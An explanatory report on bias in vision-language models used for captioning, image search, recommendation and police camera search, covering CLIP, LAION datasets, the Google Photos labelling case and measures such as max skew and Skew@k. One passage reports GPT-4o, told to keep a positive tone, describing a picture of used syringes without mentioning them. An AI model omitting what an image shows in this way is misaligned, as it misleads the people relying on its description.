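# Vision-language models in high-stakes settings: risks of captioning, search and recommendation for marginalised groups

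## What vision-language models do and how their errors harm people

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model trained on images paired with text. It can compare a picture with a phrase, or write text about a picture. Companies use these models to sort photographs, rank search results, describe images to blind people and choose what appears in a feed. Police can use the same technique to search camera footage by typing a description. The models' mistakes affect people unequally by race, gender, disability and other characteristics.

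A photograph might show a Black doctor waiting at a bus stop outside a hospital, wearing a white coat and with a stethoscope round her neck. Her sister has the picture on her phone and searches the photo library for "doctor at the bus stop". This is an ordinary request, since Google gives "Kayaking on a lake surrounded by mountains" as an example of what people can now type into Google Photos. The search returns a ranked list of pictures. If the model scores this one as a poor match for "doctor", it appears far down the list, and the sister loses a minute scrolling.

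A captioning tool describes an image in a sentence, such as "A nurse waiting for a bus." If the caption is wrong, a sighted reader can look at the picture and disregard the caption, but a blind reader has only the sentence and gets the wrong idea of who is in the photograph.

A social network's recommender uses a numerical summary of the photograph to decide which other pictures belong beside it and which users should see it, without producing any text about it. If the summary is inaccurate, the doctor's post reaches the wrong people or hardly anyone, and she cannot find out why.

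Finally, suppose a street camera takes nearly the same picture while a police officer is looking for someone else. Flock, an American company that sells camera networks to police, offers a search tool that accepts descriptions such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat". 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, published in July 2026, found hundreds of real searches for people, some of which mentioned race. If the doctor's picture is wrongly among the candidates a search returns, she may have to explain herself to the police because of a system she never used.

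### Comparing pictures with words

The photo search is the natural job of a dual encoder, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare them. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe in detail. It has two neural networks. An image encoder takes in the pixels and produces a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for a short text. A last step brings both lists to the same length, so that a photograph and a phrase become vectors in one shared space. Such a vector is an embedding. To score how well a phrase fits a photograph, the system computes their cosine similarity:

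sim(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x is the embedding of the image and y that of the text. The numerator is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors means that only their directions affect the result, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The encoders learn where to place images and texts through contrastive training. OpenAI collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. At each step, the training program took a batch of 32,768 pairs and computed the similarity of every image with every text in the batch. This gave over a billion combinations, of which only the original 32,768 were real pairs. The program then adjusted both encoders so that the real pairs scored higher and the rest lower. Radford and colleagues had first tried training a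 network to predict the exact words beside each image, but training it to match images with texts proved far more efficient.

This objective treats a text as correct if it appeared next to the image on a web page, whether or not it is true of the image. If the word "nurse" appears more often on pages showing women in white coats than on pages showing men in white coats, training will move the women's pictures towards "nurse" because that improves the score.

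A trained dual encoder can also label pictures without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a list of labels, the model embeds each one, and the image gets the label with the highest similarity, even if none of them fits well. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) found that the choice of labels and of the cut-off score can by itself change which groups of people receive offensive labels.

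CLIP can turn a small difference in similarity into a large difference in probability. Before converting similarities into probabilities, it multiplies them by a factor that it learns in training, with a ceiling of 100. At that ceiling, if "nurse" and "doctor" are the only two labels and "nurse" leads by 0.02 in cosine similarity, "nurse" gets a probability of about 88% and "doctor" about 12%, which can look like confidence to a user.

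### Writing text about a picture

The captioner is a generative vision-language model, which takes an image and a prompt and writes text. Its core is a language model, which works on a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each represented as a vector) and predicts the next token. A vision encoder typically cuts the image into small patches and converts them into vectors that the language model can process alongside those for words. *WeMM-Embedding* (Zhou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that Tencent built for its WeChat app, in which one network processes the visual and text tokens together in their original order. The captioner produces a caption by predicting a token, adding it to the sequence and predicting again.

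Each word therefore depends on the image, the prompt, the words before it and what the language model learned from its training text. When the image does not make something clear, such as the job of a woman in a white coat, the model is likely to use the more common phrase. The result may be a hallucination, a statement that the image does not support.

The prompt can also cause harmful errors. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a picture of used syringes and told it to keep the tone positive and uplifting. The model wrote a cheerful appeal for clean communities that didn't mention the syringes. Without the instruction, it did mention them.

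The two types of model therefore make different errors. A dual encoder can only score words that somebody supplies, so it can give a picture an insulting label only if that label is among them. A generative model can use any word in its vocabulary, and may mention a person's race, gender or occupation when nobody asked for it.

The distinction between generative and contrastive models has become less clear, however. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google retrained its generative model, Gemini, with a contrastive objective so that it averages its token vectors into a single embedding of 3,072 numbers. One network now handles text, images, audio and video, whereas CLIP needed a separate encoder for each kind of input. The embeddings are still compared by cosine similarity. But because the new model builds on what Gemini had already learned, its biases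 may also come from that earlier training, not only from the pairs used in contrastive training.

### One set of embeddings, many products

Once a company has stored an embedding for every picture, it can use the same similarity calculation in several products. Labelling compares a picture with a list of labels. Retrieval ranks stored pictures by their similarity to a query, or texts by their similarity to a picture. Semantic search is retrieval with a query in everyday language, so a search for "physician" can find pictures that nobody tagged with that word. A recommendation system can compare pictures with each other, or pass the embeddings to another model that predicts what a user will click on.

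Building a new model for each of these would be wasteful, and large companies don't do it. *PinCLIP* (Beal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an embedding model that supplies dozens of production models at Pinterest, across the home feed, search, related pictures and advertising. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), also from Pinterest, describes using the same embeddings to gather pictures into collections that match likely search queries. Tencent uses its embeddings for recommendation and search in several parts of WeChat, including its video channels and e-commerce services.

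So if the model places the doctor's photograph too close to "nurse", that one error can cause it to rank low in a search for doctors, appear beside pictures of nursing uniforms and be recommended to users who like those pictures. Herlihy and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a tagging system labels a person as an animal and the tag then produces offensive recommendations for users who interact with the picture.

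A model can also inherit flaws from other models used to prepare its training data. About 30% of the images on Pinterest had a missing or poor title or description, so Beal and colleagues filled gaps with captions from two existing models, BLIP and LLaVA. They then used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each text matched its image, and discarded pairs with low scores. If CLIP gives low scores to accurate captions of some group of people, this step removes those pairs before Pinterest's own model is trained.

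A bias in the shared embedding could reach products this way, but whether it does needs to be measured in each product. The gains that Beal and colleagues report, such as 15% more saves of fresh content, are averages over all users and would not reveal such a bias. Sharing also has a benefit, since a repair to the common embedding can reach every product that depends on it.

### High-stakes uses and kinds of harm

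A use is high-stakes if an error can deprive someone of liberty, health, safety, income or access to a service. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, lists housing, employment, social services, finance, education and healthcare among the domains that affect people's material well-being. Policing belongs with them. The term describes the use rather than the model, because the same embedding that wastes a minute of the sister's time could, in a police search, take up the doctor's afternoon or do worse harm.

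A marginalised group consists of people who already face disadvantage or exclusion because of a shared characteristic such as race, gender, disability or poverty. Errors often harm its members more than other people. For example, a wrong description of a medicine bottle is more dangerous to someone who can't read the label to check it.

Shelby and colleagues sort harms into five types, three of which have fairly settled definitions in machine learning. A representational harm demeans, stereotypes, misdescribes or erases a group; tagging a female doctor as a nurse is a standard example. An allocative harm unfairly withholds a resource or opportunity, or imposes a burden. For instance, when advertisers target housing adverts by race, some people see fewer homes they could rent or buy. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for one group. Herlihy and colleagues give the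 example of a user who asks for "makeup for darker skintones" and gets results that don't take skin tone into account.

One error can cause all of these harms at once. Suppose the doctor sells pictures of herself at work through a stock-photo site, and the site's model tags them "nurse". The tag repeats a stereotype. Buyers who search for "doctor" don't find the pictures, so she loses sales. She also has to correct by hand tags that the site gets right for her male colleagues. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) classes this extra work as a quality-of-service harm, under the heading of increased labour. Such overlap seems to be normal. Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the works they reviewed.

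Not everyone agrees on when a representational harm has occurred. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, separate what a system does from its effects in the world. They class stereotyping as something a system does when it treats the members of a group as alike and as different from everyone else, even if the stereotype is flattering. They hold that the harm is the strengthening of an unjust social hierarchy, and that it happens as soon as the system produces the output. A reader who thinks that harm requires an effect on somebody's beliefs, feelings or circumstances will want more evidence than the output. The disagreement affects how much a count of stereotyped captions can prove, and bad outputs are much easier to count than their effects are to trace.

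*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), a study of image tagging, argued that computer vision systems are less prone to allocative harms because people do not typically use them to distribute opportunities or resources. That reasoning suits software that tags holiday pictures, but it applies poorly to a system that helps decide whom the police stop.

### Accuracy, association and outcome

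People often use "bias" to mean lower accuracy for a group, a stereotyped association or an unequal outcome, and any of these can occur without the others.

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still have a stereotyped association that the accuracy figures don't show. For example, a model might correctly label 90 of 100 female doctors and 90 of 100 male doctors, but label all ten remaining women "nurse" while its ten errors about men are spread across "chemist", "pharmacist" and "butcher".

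A system that searches camera footage might lose detail on dark skin in poor light, and so often miss a tattoo that it would find on a pale arm. Such a system is less accurate for dark-skinned people even though it does not associate them with any particular trait.

Outcomes can be unequal without either fault. A search tool that makes no errors will still put one group under more suspicion if officers use it mostly in one neighbourhood or repeatedly search for people of the same race. Conversely, a model that favours the label "nurse" may be used in a family's photo library for years without harming anyone.

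The evidence for each also differs. To compare accuracy, a tester needs pictures with known right answers, sorted by group. Associations are easier to study because anyone who can download a model can check how close it places pictures of women and men to a list of job titles. Studying outcomes requires records of who was stopped, hired or shown to buyers, which the company or agency that runs the system usually holds. A finding of one kind is therefore weak evidence for another. In particular, a stereotyped association in a laboratory test shows one way people could be harmed, but not how often they are.

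### Which models are in use in late 2026

Several generations of vision-language models are in use at once. CLIP, now five years old, is still used inside newer systems, for example in Pinterest's data filter. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a later family of encoders with the same general design. Google's researchers trained them on data adjusted to reduce bias, and the encoders showed much less of what the researchers call representation bias than their predecessor. The newest embedding models process every input through a single network. They include Gemini Embedding 2 from May 2026, Tencent's WeMM-Embedding from August, and the openly available model described in *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to run even where computing power is scarce. *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) covers similar products from Cohere and Nomic AI.

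Outsiders often cannot tell which of these, if any, a given search box uses. McHugh-Johnson (2026), in *9 fun questions to try asking Google Photos*, says that the conversational search in Google Photos uses "Gemini models", a name that covers several generations. On its product page, Flock credits its search tool to "powerful AI" and names no model. A bias that researchers have measured in CLIP may be present, weaker or absent in such a product, and outsiders can find out only by testing it.

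## How training data leads models to attach harmful labels to people

Zero-shot classification always picks one of the user's labels, so a badly chosen list can force the model to give someone an insulting label. If a user gives CLIP the photograph of the doctor at the bus stop and offers only "criminal" and "animal", the model will label her one or the other. Developers can set a minimum score below which a picture gets no label, but they have to add this safeguard themselves.

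CLIP turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax. With the scaling factor at its ceiling of 100, and s_i as the cosine similarity between the image and label i, the probability of that label is

p_i = exp(100 s_i) / Σ_j exp(100 s_j)

where the sum runs over every label on the list. The ratio between the probabilities of two labels, a and b, depends only on the gap between their scores:

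p_a / p_b = exp(100 (s_a − s_b))

A gap of 0.02 gives e², so label a is about 7.4 times as probable as label b. A gap of 0.05 makes it about 148 times as probable. So if a slight bias in the training data moves one group's pictures 0.02 closer to an insulting word and leaves the other scores unchanged, the odds of that word against any other label rise more than sevenfold.

### The Google Photos case

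Software was attaching insulting labels to people years before CLIP. Within a couple of months of the Google Photos app's release in May 2015, a software developer, Jacky Alciné, found that it had filed pictures of himself and a friend, who are both Black, under "gorillas". ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) reported that the company apologised and, as an immediate fix, removed the tag. A Google executive said at the time that the app had also labelled people of all races as dogs. The gorilla label was more insulting because racists have compared Black people with apes for centuries and used the comparison to justify slavery.

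In The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), two former Google employees blame the training data, which had too few pictures of Black people, and say Google missed the fault because it asked too few employees to try the feature before release. The newspaper also tested Google Photos on 44 images. The app found cats and kangaroos, but none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's app performed similarly.

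Google's spokesman told the newspaper that the benefit of labelling apes and monkeys "does not outweigh the risk of harm". New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018) had already called the block a shoddy work-around. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, defended removing the label, at least for a time, arguing that people seldom need to label a gorilla.

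Mitchell's argument seems right for gorillas, but a block removes only one output. The cause of the error stays in the model and may produce other errors. Years later, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, and the company rushed to fix the problem before release, a person familiar with the matter told The New York Times. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a 2020 case in which Google's image-labelling software called a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun".

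Blocking also works less well now that people can search in their own words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user whose searches for "cannabis" failed, while searches for "hemp" brought up photos of the same plants.

### OpenAI's 2021 test of CLIP

Anyone using CLIP can put "gorilla" on the list of labels, and Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI did so deliberately. They had a large version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, label 10,000 images from FairFace, a collection of face photographs sorted by race, gender and age. Fourteen of the labels combined each of seven racial categories with each of two genders. The researchers added four animal labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three about crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). The percentages of faces that received an added label were as follows.

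| FairFace category | Crime label | Animal label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 | 30.8 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 | 30.4 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 | 32.0 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 | 14.5 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Each image received only one label, so the last column is the sum of the other two. Black, White and Indian faces received an insulting label about equally often, but the kind of insult differed. Black faces had by far the highest rate of animal labels, which repeats the Google Photos error. White faces had the highest rate of crime labels, so this test is poor evidence that CLIP links Black people in particular with crime. Men received crime labels more often than women (16.5% against 9.8%).

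The published results don't settle why White faces came first. The ordinary labels may be part of the reason. If "White man" matches pictures of White men only loosely, any other label on the list can more easily score higher for those pictures.

An accuracy test would not have revealed this. Radford and colleagues, who report the same experiment, found that CLIP classified gender correctly more than 95% of the time in every racial category.

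The 14.4% figure does not hold for every version of CLIP, either. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022), a study of how to reduce bias, repeated the exercise with a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, and the same added labels. It reports animal labels for only 0.2% of Black faces and no more than 0.2% of any other group. OpenAI trained both models, so a developer who swaps one for the other could nearly eliminate the worst result in the table or introduce it.

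### How the list of labels changes the result

In OpenAI's test, people under 20 received the added crime and animal labels most often, and the list of labels had no word for a young person. When Agarwal and colleagues added "child", the share of 10- to 19-year-olds given a crime or animal label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. Among people in their thirties, the share fell only from 13.9% to 13.4%.

Adding the label "child" did not change the model. A teenager's picture was exactly as close to "criminal" as before, but it was now often closer to "child". A developer who saw only the second set of results might think the model was safe for young people, but it would again label some of them "criminal" if a customer's list of labels left out "child".

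The probability threshold for keeping a label can have a similar effect. Agarwal and colleagues also ran CLIP on photographs of members of the US Congress with a list of 300 occupations. At a threshold of 4%, the leading labels for both men and women were terms such as "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" also appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A second list combined the labels that image services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same photographs. With that list, CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" more often to men, and words about hair and appearance more often to women.

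*What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) reports that drawing a circle round a person in a picture can lead CLIP to attach crime-related labels to them. In one test, the researchers circled a man and a woman in an ordinary photograph and gave CLIP the labels "woman", "man", "missing person" and "suspected murderer" to choose from. They suspect that CLIP's training data included missing-person notices and police footage in which somebody had marked a face. They could not check, because OpenAI has never released the data.

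### Harmful associations in the training data

Researchers looking for such causes mostly use LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs that its makers intended as an open substitute for OpenAI's dataset. Its texts are alt text, the descriptions that web authors attach to images. Alt text is meant for blind people's screen readers, but many authors write it to attract search engines.

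Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, searched the collection soon after its release and found that words such as "Asian", "aunty" and "Latina" returned pornographic images. Because the search tool might have been at fault, they also counted captions. Of the 37,769 entries whose text contained "Latina", 28% also had a word such as "porn" or "sex" in the text or web address. Of those containing "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, 34% did. These counts are rough, since the word list included "hot" and "adult", which have innocent uses. But contrastive training rewards a model for matching each picture with its own caption, so pairs like these teach it to place "Latina" near pornography.

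The most thorough study of the dataset so far is *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* by Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025). They used software to find the people in every image they could still download and to label each of about 200 million figures with a perceived gender and a perceived race or ethnicity. To train the labelling software, they had three existing vision-language models label sample images and generally kept only the images on which all three agreed. Two people checked 648 of the finished labels, and on race they agreed with the software almost as often as with each other.

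Men made up about 42% of the figures and women 35%. White people were the largest racial group at about 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The software could not assign a race to more than half of the figures.

The researchers then collected the images whose captions contained any of 63 words about crime, and compared the people in them with the people in the whole dataset. If captions mentioned crime regardless of who was pictured, each group's share would be the same in both. Men's share was 57% higher in the collected images. The share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about triple, and that of people perceived as Black was 51% higher. The Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian shares were between 13% and 20% higher, while the White and East Asian shares were each 22% lower.

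These figures count who appears beside a word, and a caption about a robbery may accompany a picture of the victim, a police officer or an actor. This hardly affects what the model learns, however, because contrastive training associates the whole image with the whole caption. The labelling software is a more serious worry. It learned "Middle Eastern" from pictures whose captions mentioned related countries and terms, and many of those pictures may be news photographs of war. If the software came to rely on soldiers and rubble as clues, the 206% figure is too high.

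Girrbach and colleagues say their counts confirm OpenAI's 2021 findings. The claim holds for men but not for White people, who appear beside crime words less often than expected in LAION-400M but had the highest rate of crime labels in OpenAI's test. OpenAI used different data and an unusual list of labels, and either could explain the mismatch.

To test whether models learn such patterns, the researchers took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of matching pictures that showed women, excluding pictures that showed both genders. They then measured the word's gender lean in CLIP models trained on the same dataset. This lean is the word's average similarity to pictures of women minus its average similarity to pictures of men, divided by the standard deviation of all those similarities. Words matched with a higher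 share of women tended to lean more towards women in the models, and this share predicted between 57% and 71% of the variation in lean between words, depending on which photographs the researchers used for the comparison. For Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, the figure was about 64%. The usual summary is that simple co-occurrence in the data predicts 60 to 70% of gender bias.

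This is good evidence that the data matter, but not proof, because nobody retrained a model on altered captions to see whether the lean would change. The 60 to 70% figure is also not an estimate of the share of harmful labels that come from the data, because the test concerned gender and mostly harmless words. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White.

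Data can therefore cause harmful labels in at least two ways. The Google employees described a shortage, in which a model is trained on too few pictures of a group to recognise its members reliably. LAION-400M also has skewed associations, in which pictures of a group are paired with the wrong words. More pictures would help with a shortage, but they could make the associations worse if they came from the same websites with the same kind of captions.

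### Whom the data filter leaves out

Dataset builders filter the image-caption pairs they collect from the web because many have useless captions, such as "blank" or a string of keywords. LAION-400M, for example, keeps only pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP gave a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. CLIP's existing associations can therefore pass to models trained on the remaining pairs.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, measured the effect of filtering on CommonPool, a dataset that researchers use to compare filtering methods. They ran the standard filter on 12.8 million image-caption pairs and kept the best-scoring 30%. The filter removed captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" much more often than captions with other identity words. English captions passed 48% of the time, and captions in non-Western languages passed least often.

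The researchers used Amazon's face-analysis software on a sample of 100,000 images, about 11,000 of which showed a single face. Images of men outnumbered images of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The filter passed men's pictures only 3.8 percentage points more often, but this had a large effect because the overall pass rate was about 30%. Pictures of older women did particularly badly, while among the young, pictures of girls and women passed more often than those of boys and men.

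Pictures that the researchers' method grouped with Black faces passed most often and those it grouped with Asian faces least often, which is not the pattern the crime and animal labels might suggest. A high pass rate does not guarantee fair treatment, because it does not measure the content of the captions that passed with the pictures. Captions that mentioned both women and Asian identity passed more often than those that mentioned men and Asian identity. Hong and colleagues connect this difference with the sexualised portrayal of Asian women.

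The study shows what the filter removed, but not always why. The filter may have removed more examples of some groups because they appear more often on websites with careless captions. Whatever the reason, a model trained on the filtered data will have fewer examples of those groups.

### Whether more data helps

A larger dataset can contain a higher proportion of hateful captions, although many developers hoped that quantity would drown out the bad ones. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared samples from LAION-400M and its successor LAION-2B, a set of about two billion English image-caption pairs for which LAION lowered the filter's threshold from 0.3 to 0.28. Software that detects hateful, targeted or aggressive language flagged 0.298% of the captions sampled from LAION-400M and 0.344% of those from LAION-2B.

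The larger dataset had a slightly higher proportion of captions flagged as hateful, about five more in every 10,000, and the difference was statistically significant. It also had five times as many captions, so it contained far more hateful text in total. The detector does make mistakes, however. One caption it scored as aggressive was a joke begging a man to burn his trousers.

The effect on the models is harder to determine. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 models from OpenCLIP, a project that trains open versions of CLIP. The test used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects consented to take part and stated their own race and gender. The eight possible labels were "human being" and OpenAI's seven insulting ones. The table shows the percentage of men whom three types of model labelled "criminal". B (base) models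 have about 150 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and L (large) models have about 428 million. The last number in each model's name is the width in pixels of the patches the model cuts a picture into.

| Model | Training pairs | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 400 million | 89.0 | 84.1 | 62.6 | 41.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 billion | 49.5 | 38.5 | 26.9 | 9.6 |
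| ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 99.5 | 98.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 2 billion | 79.6 | 51.0 | 33.3 | 9.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 12.4 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2 billion | 77.4 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 28.9 |

With more data, the two smaller models used "criminal" much less and the large model used it much more. The paper's summary says the rate for Black men rose "by 65%" in the large model, but the increase was 65 percentage points, or sixfold. Black men had the highest rate in every row of the table, which is its most worrying result and does not depend on whether scale helps.

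The rates themselves are less reliable. A model that labels 99.5% of Black men and 88.9% of Asian men as criminals has probably failed at the task in some general way. Few people caption a photograph "human being". The portraits may add to the problem because they look rather like police mugshots, with unsmiling people in identical grey T-shirts against a white background. That could raise the rate for everybody, though it wouldn't explain the differences between groups. Birhane and colleagues warn that replacing "human being" with a synonym could reverse the results, and that batch size and the length of training probably mattered too.

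### Measuring skew and harm separately

A single percentage can't show both how often a model gives a harmful label and how unequally it does so. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, therefore report two measures. The harm rate is the share of all images that receive the harmful label, whichever group they show. Max skew compares two groups. If p_A and p_B are the shares of groups A and B that receive the label, then

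max skew = max( |p_A − p_B| / p_B , |p_B − p_A| / p_A )

which is the same as the larger share divided by the smaller, minus one. Suppose a model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men "criminal". The difference of four points is 50% of the smaller share and 33% of the larger, so max skew is 0.5. If the two groups are the same size, the harm rate is 10%.

If a developer halves both shares, to 6% and 4%, the harm rate falls to 5% and max skew stays at 0.5. Shares of 0.3% and 0.1% give a max skew of 2, although they affect few people. Max skew can therefore be high when a model makes few errors, and low when it attaches harmful labels to every group at the same high rate.

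Al Sahili and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models trained on the LAION datasets. They tested the models on FairFace, which contains only cropped faces, and PATA, which has 4,934 pictures of people in settings such as offices and laboratories. The table gives the skew in crime-related labels before any attempt to reduce it. With more than two racial groups, the figure is an average over all pairs.

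| Model | Training data | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | OpenAI, 400 million | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| CLIP L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| OpenCLIP B/32 | LAION, 400 million | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| OpenCLIP B/32 | LAION, 2 billion | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| OpenCLIP L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
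| OpenCLIP L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

The paper's abstract says that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION's, at the same model and dataset size, improves gender fairness and worsens racial skew. For crime labels, the results mostly show the opposite. In four comparisons, covering two model sizes and two sets of test images, LAION's data gave higher gender skew in three and lower racial skew in three. The body of the paper also contradicts the abstract on gender, calling OpenCLIP, the LAION-trained model, systematically more biased.

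The choice of test images can also reverse a conclusion. The large CLIP has nearly three times the racial skew of the small one on FairFace, but less than half on PATA. On both sets, the larger CLIP has much less gender skew than the smaller one, and the larger OpenCLIP models have more racial skew than the smaller ones at either dataset size. Increasing the training data from 400 million to two billion pairs raised skew in six of eight comparisons, including both comparisons of racial skew in the large model.

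The study also found that models ranked words for a cold or unfriendly character first for up to 62% of FairFace portraits, and crime labels for at most 13%. Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that developers should give priority to the unflattering adjectives. But the word lists pair each positive trait with a negative one, so a model choosing at random would pick a negative word about half the time. The highest rate, 62%, is only modestly above that, and several models fell well below 50%.

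### What the studies establish about data and size

Comparisons of a few public models usually include only one training run for each combination of model size and dataset, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the gaps between models. A much larger sample helps with this. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models trained on 24 datasets.

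The experiments used two tasks, neither of which tested harmful labels. One was to tell blond hair from other colours, which is hard for models that associate blondness with women and so misjudge blond men. The other was to tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures, some of which showed a pickup truck against an urban background. The measure was worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the subgroup it handles worst.

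Larger models were better at ordinary image recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy (1 means a perfect match in ranking and 0 means no relation). The correlation fell to 0.48 for the hair task and 0.05 for the cars. When only model size changed, the larger model did better at ordinary recognition in 25 of 26 comparisons, but its worst-group accuracy on the cars was 4.2 points lower on average. The amount of training data correlated more consistently with performance, at 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars.

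This result is compatible with the finding that LAION-2B made matters worse. Sarridis and colleagues compared datasets ranging from 13 million to 12.8 billion pairs, and very small datasets produce poor models. They found little difference between LAION-400M and LAION-2B, with average worst-group accuracies on the cars of 60.3% and 62.2%. How the builders selected the data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered set of two billion pairs averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for an unfiltered set of similar size. Part of that gap may come from the models, since the two averages cover different model designs.

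Together, the studies provide strong evidence that training data shape a model's associations, at least for gender. They don't show whether OpenAI's or LAION's data are fairer, because the result changes with the characteristic, the model and the test images. Adding more data from the same source does not solve the problem, and in large OpenCLIP models it was associated with more racial skew in crime labels. A larger model may be better or worse. Anyone choosing between two models therefore needs to test both.

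The rates of harmful labels are much less certain, because they depend on lists of labels that researchers wrote to provoke errors. A large OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B labelled 77.4% of the Black men in the Chicago portraits "criminal". Al Sahili and colleagues found that the same type of model gave crime-related labels to 3% of FairFace portraits. Neither rate predicts what would happen in a product. However biased its embeddings are, a photo app can't make these mistakes if its fixed list has no words for crimes or apes, but a search box that accepts any phrase can, because its users write the labels.

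## Bias in image search

When a user searches a photo library for "doctor", a search engine built on a dual encoder ranks the pictures without determining whether any of them shows a doctor. It embeds the word, scores every stored picture by its cosine similarity to that embedding, and shows the few with the highest scores, in descending order. The number shown, usually written k, depends on how many fit on a page.

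Like zero-shot classification, an image search without a minimum score returns results even when no image matches the query. A search for "thief" in wedding photographs returns the guests whose pictures score highest, and a search of camera footage can make the same error.

### How a small difference fills the first page

Suppose a collection has 10,000 portraits, half of men and half of women. In each group the scores for "doctor" follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the men's average is 0.01 higher. That is a modest difference. If someone picks one man and one woman at random, the man's picture has the higher score only about 64% of the time. But the share of men rises steeply towards the top of the ranking:

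| Pictures shown | Expected share of men |
|---|---|
| Best-scoring half | 60% |
| Best-scoring tenth | 71% |
| Top 10 of 10,000 | 85% |
| Top 10 of 1,000,000 | 91% |

A bell curve thins out quickly at its edges, so the group with the slightly higher average has several times as many pictures among the highest scores, which are the only ones searchers see. A bigger collection makes the first page of results more one-sided, even when the model and the gap between the groups' averages stay the same. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, so the exact percentages are only illustrative.

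Results from real models are less extreme but show a skew in the same direction. In *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval*, Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study in which an average of 6.4 of CLIP's top ten pictures showed men when the query didn't mention gender. They object that such studies attribute the skew to the model and ignore the make-up of the image collection. If 64% of the pictures in the collection showed men, a model with no gender bias would produce the same average.

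### Skew@k and the choice of target

Researchers often measure a lopsided page with Skew@k. For a group g, it is the natural logarithm of the group's share of the top k results divided by its target share:

Skew_g@k = ln( share of g in the top k / target share of g )

A skew of zero means the group has exactly its target share. If the target is 50% for each group, as in a balanced collection, and 8 of the top 10 "doctor" results are men, the men's skew is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and the women's is ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. The two values differ in size because men have 1.6 times their target share and women have 0.4 times theirs. If all ten results are men, the women's skew is minus infinity, and testers need a workaround. Max skew is a different measure, which compares two groups' rates of harmful labels.

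A single search is weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased engine searching a balanced collection would still return eight or more people of the same gender out of ten in about 11% of searches by chance. Testers therefore need to average over many queries.

The harder problem is choosing the target, since the same page can look badly skewed or perfectly fair depending on the target. The table compares the page of eight men and two women with three targets. The 60% and 80% figures are hypothetical.

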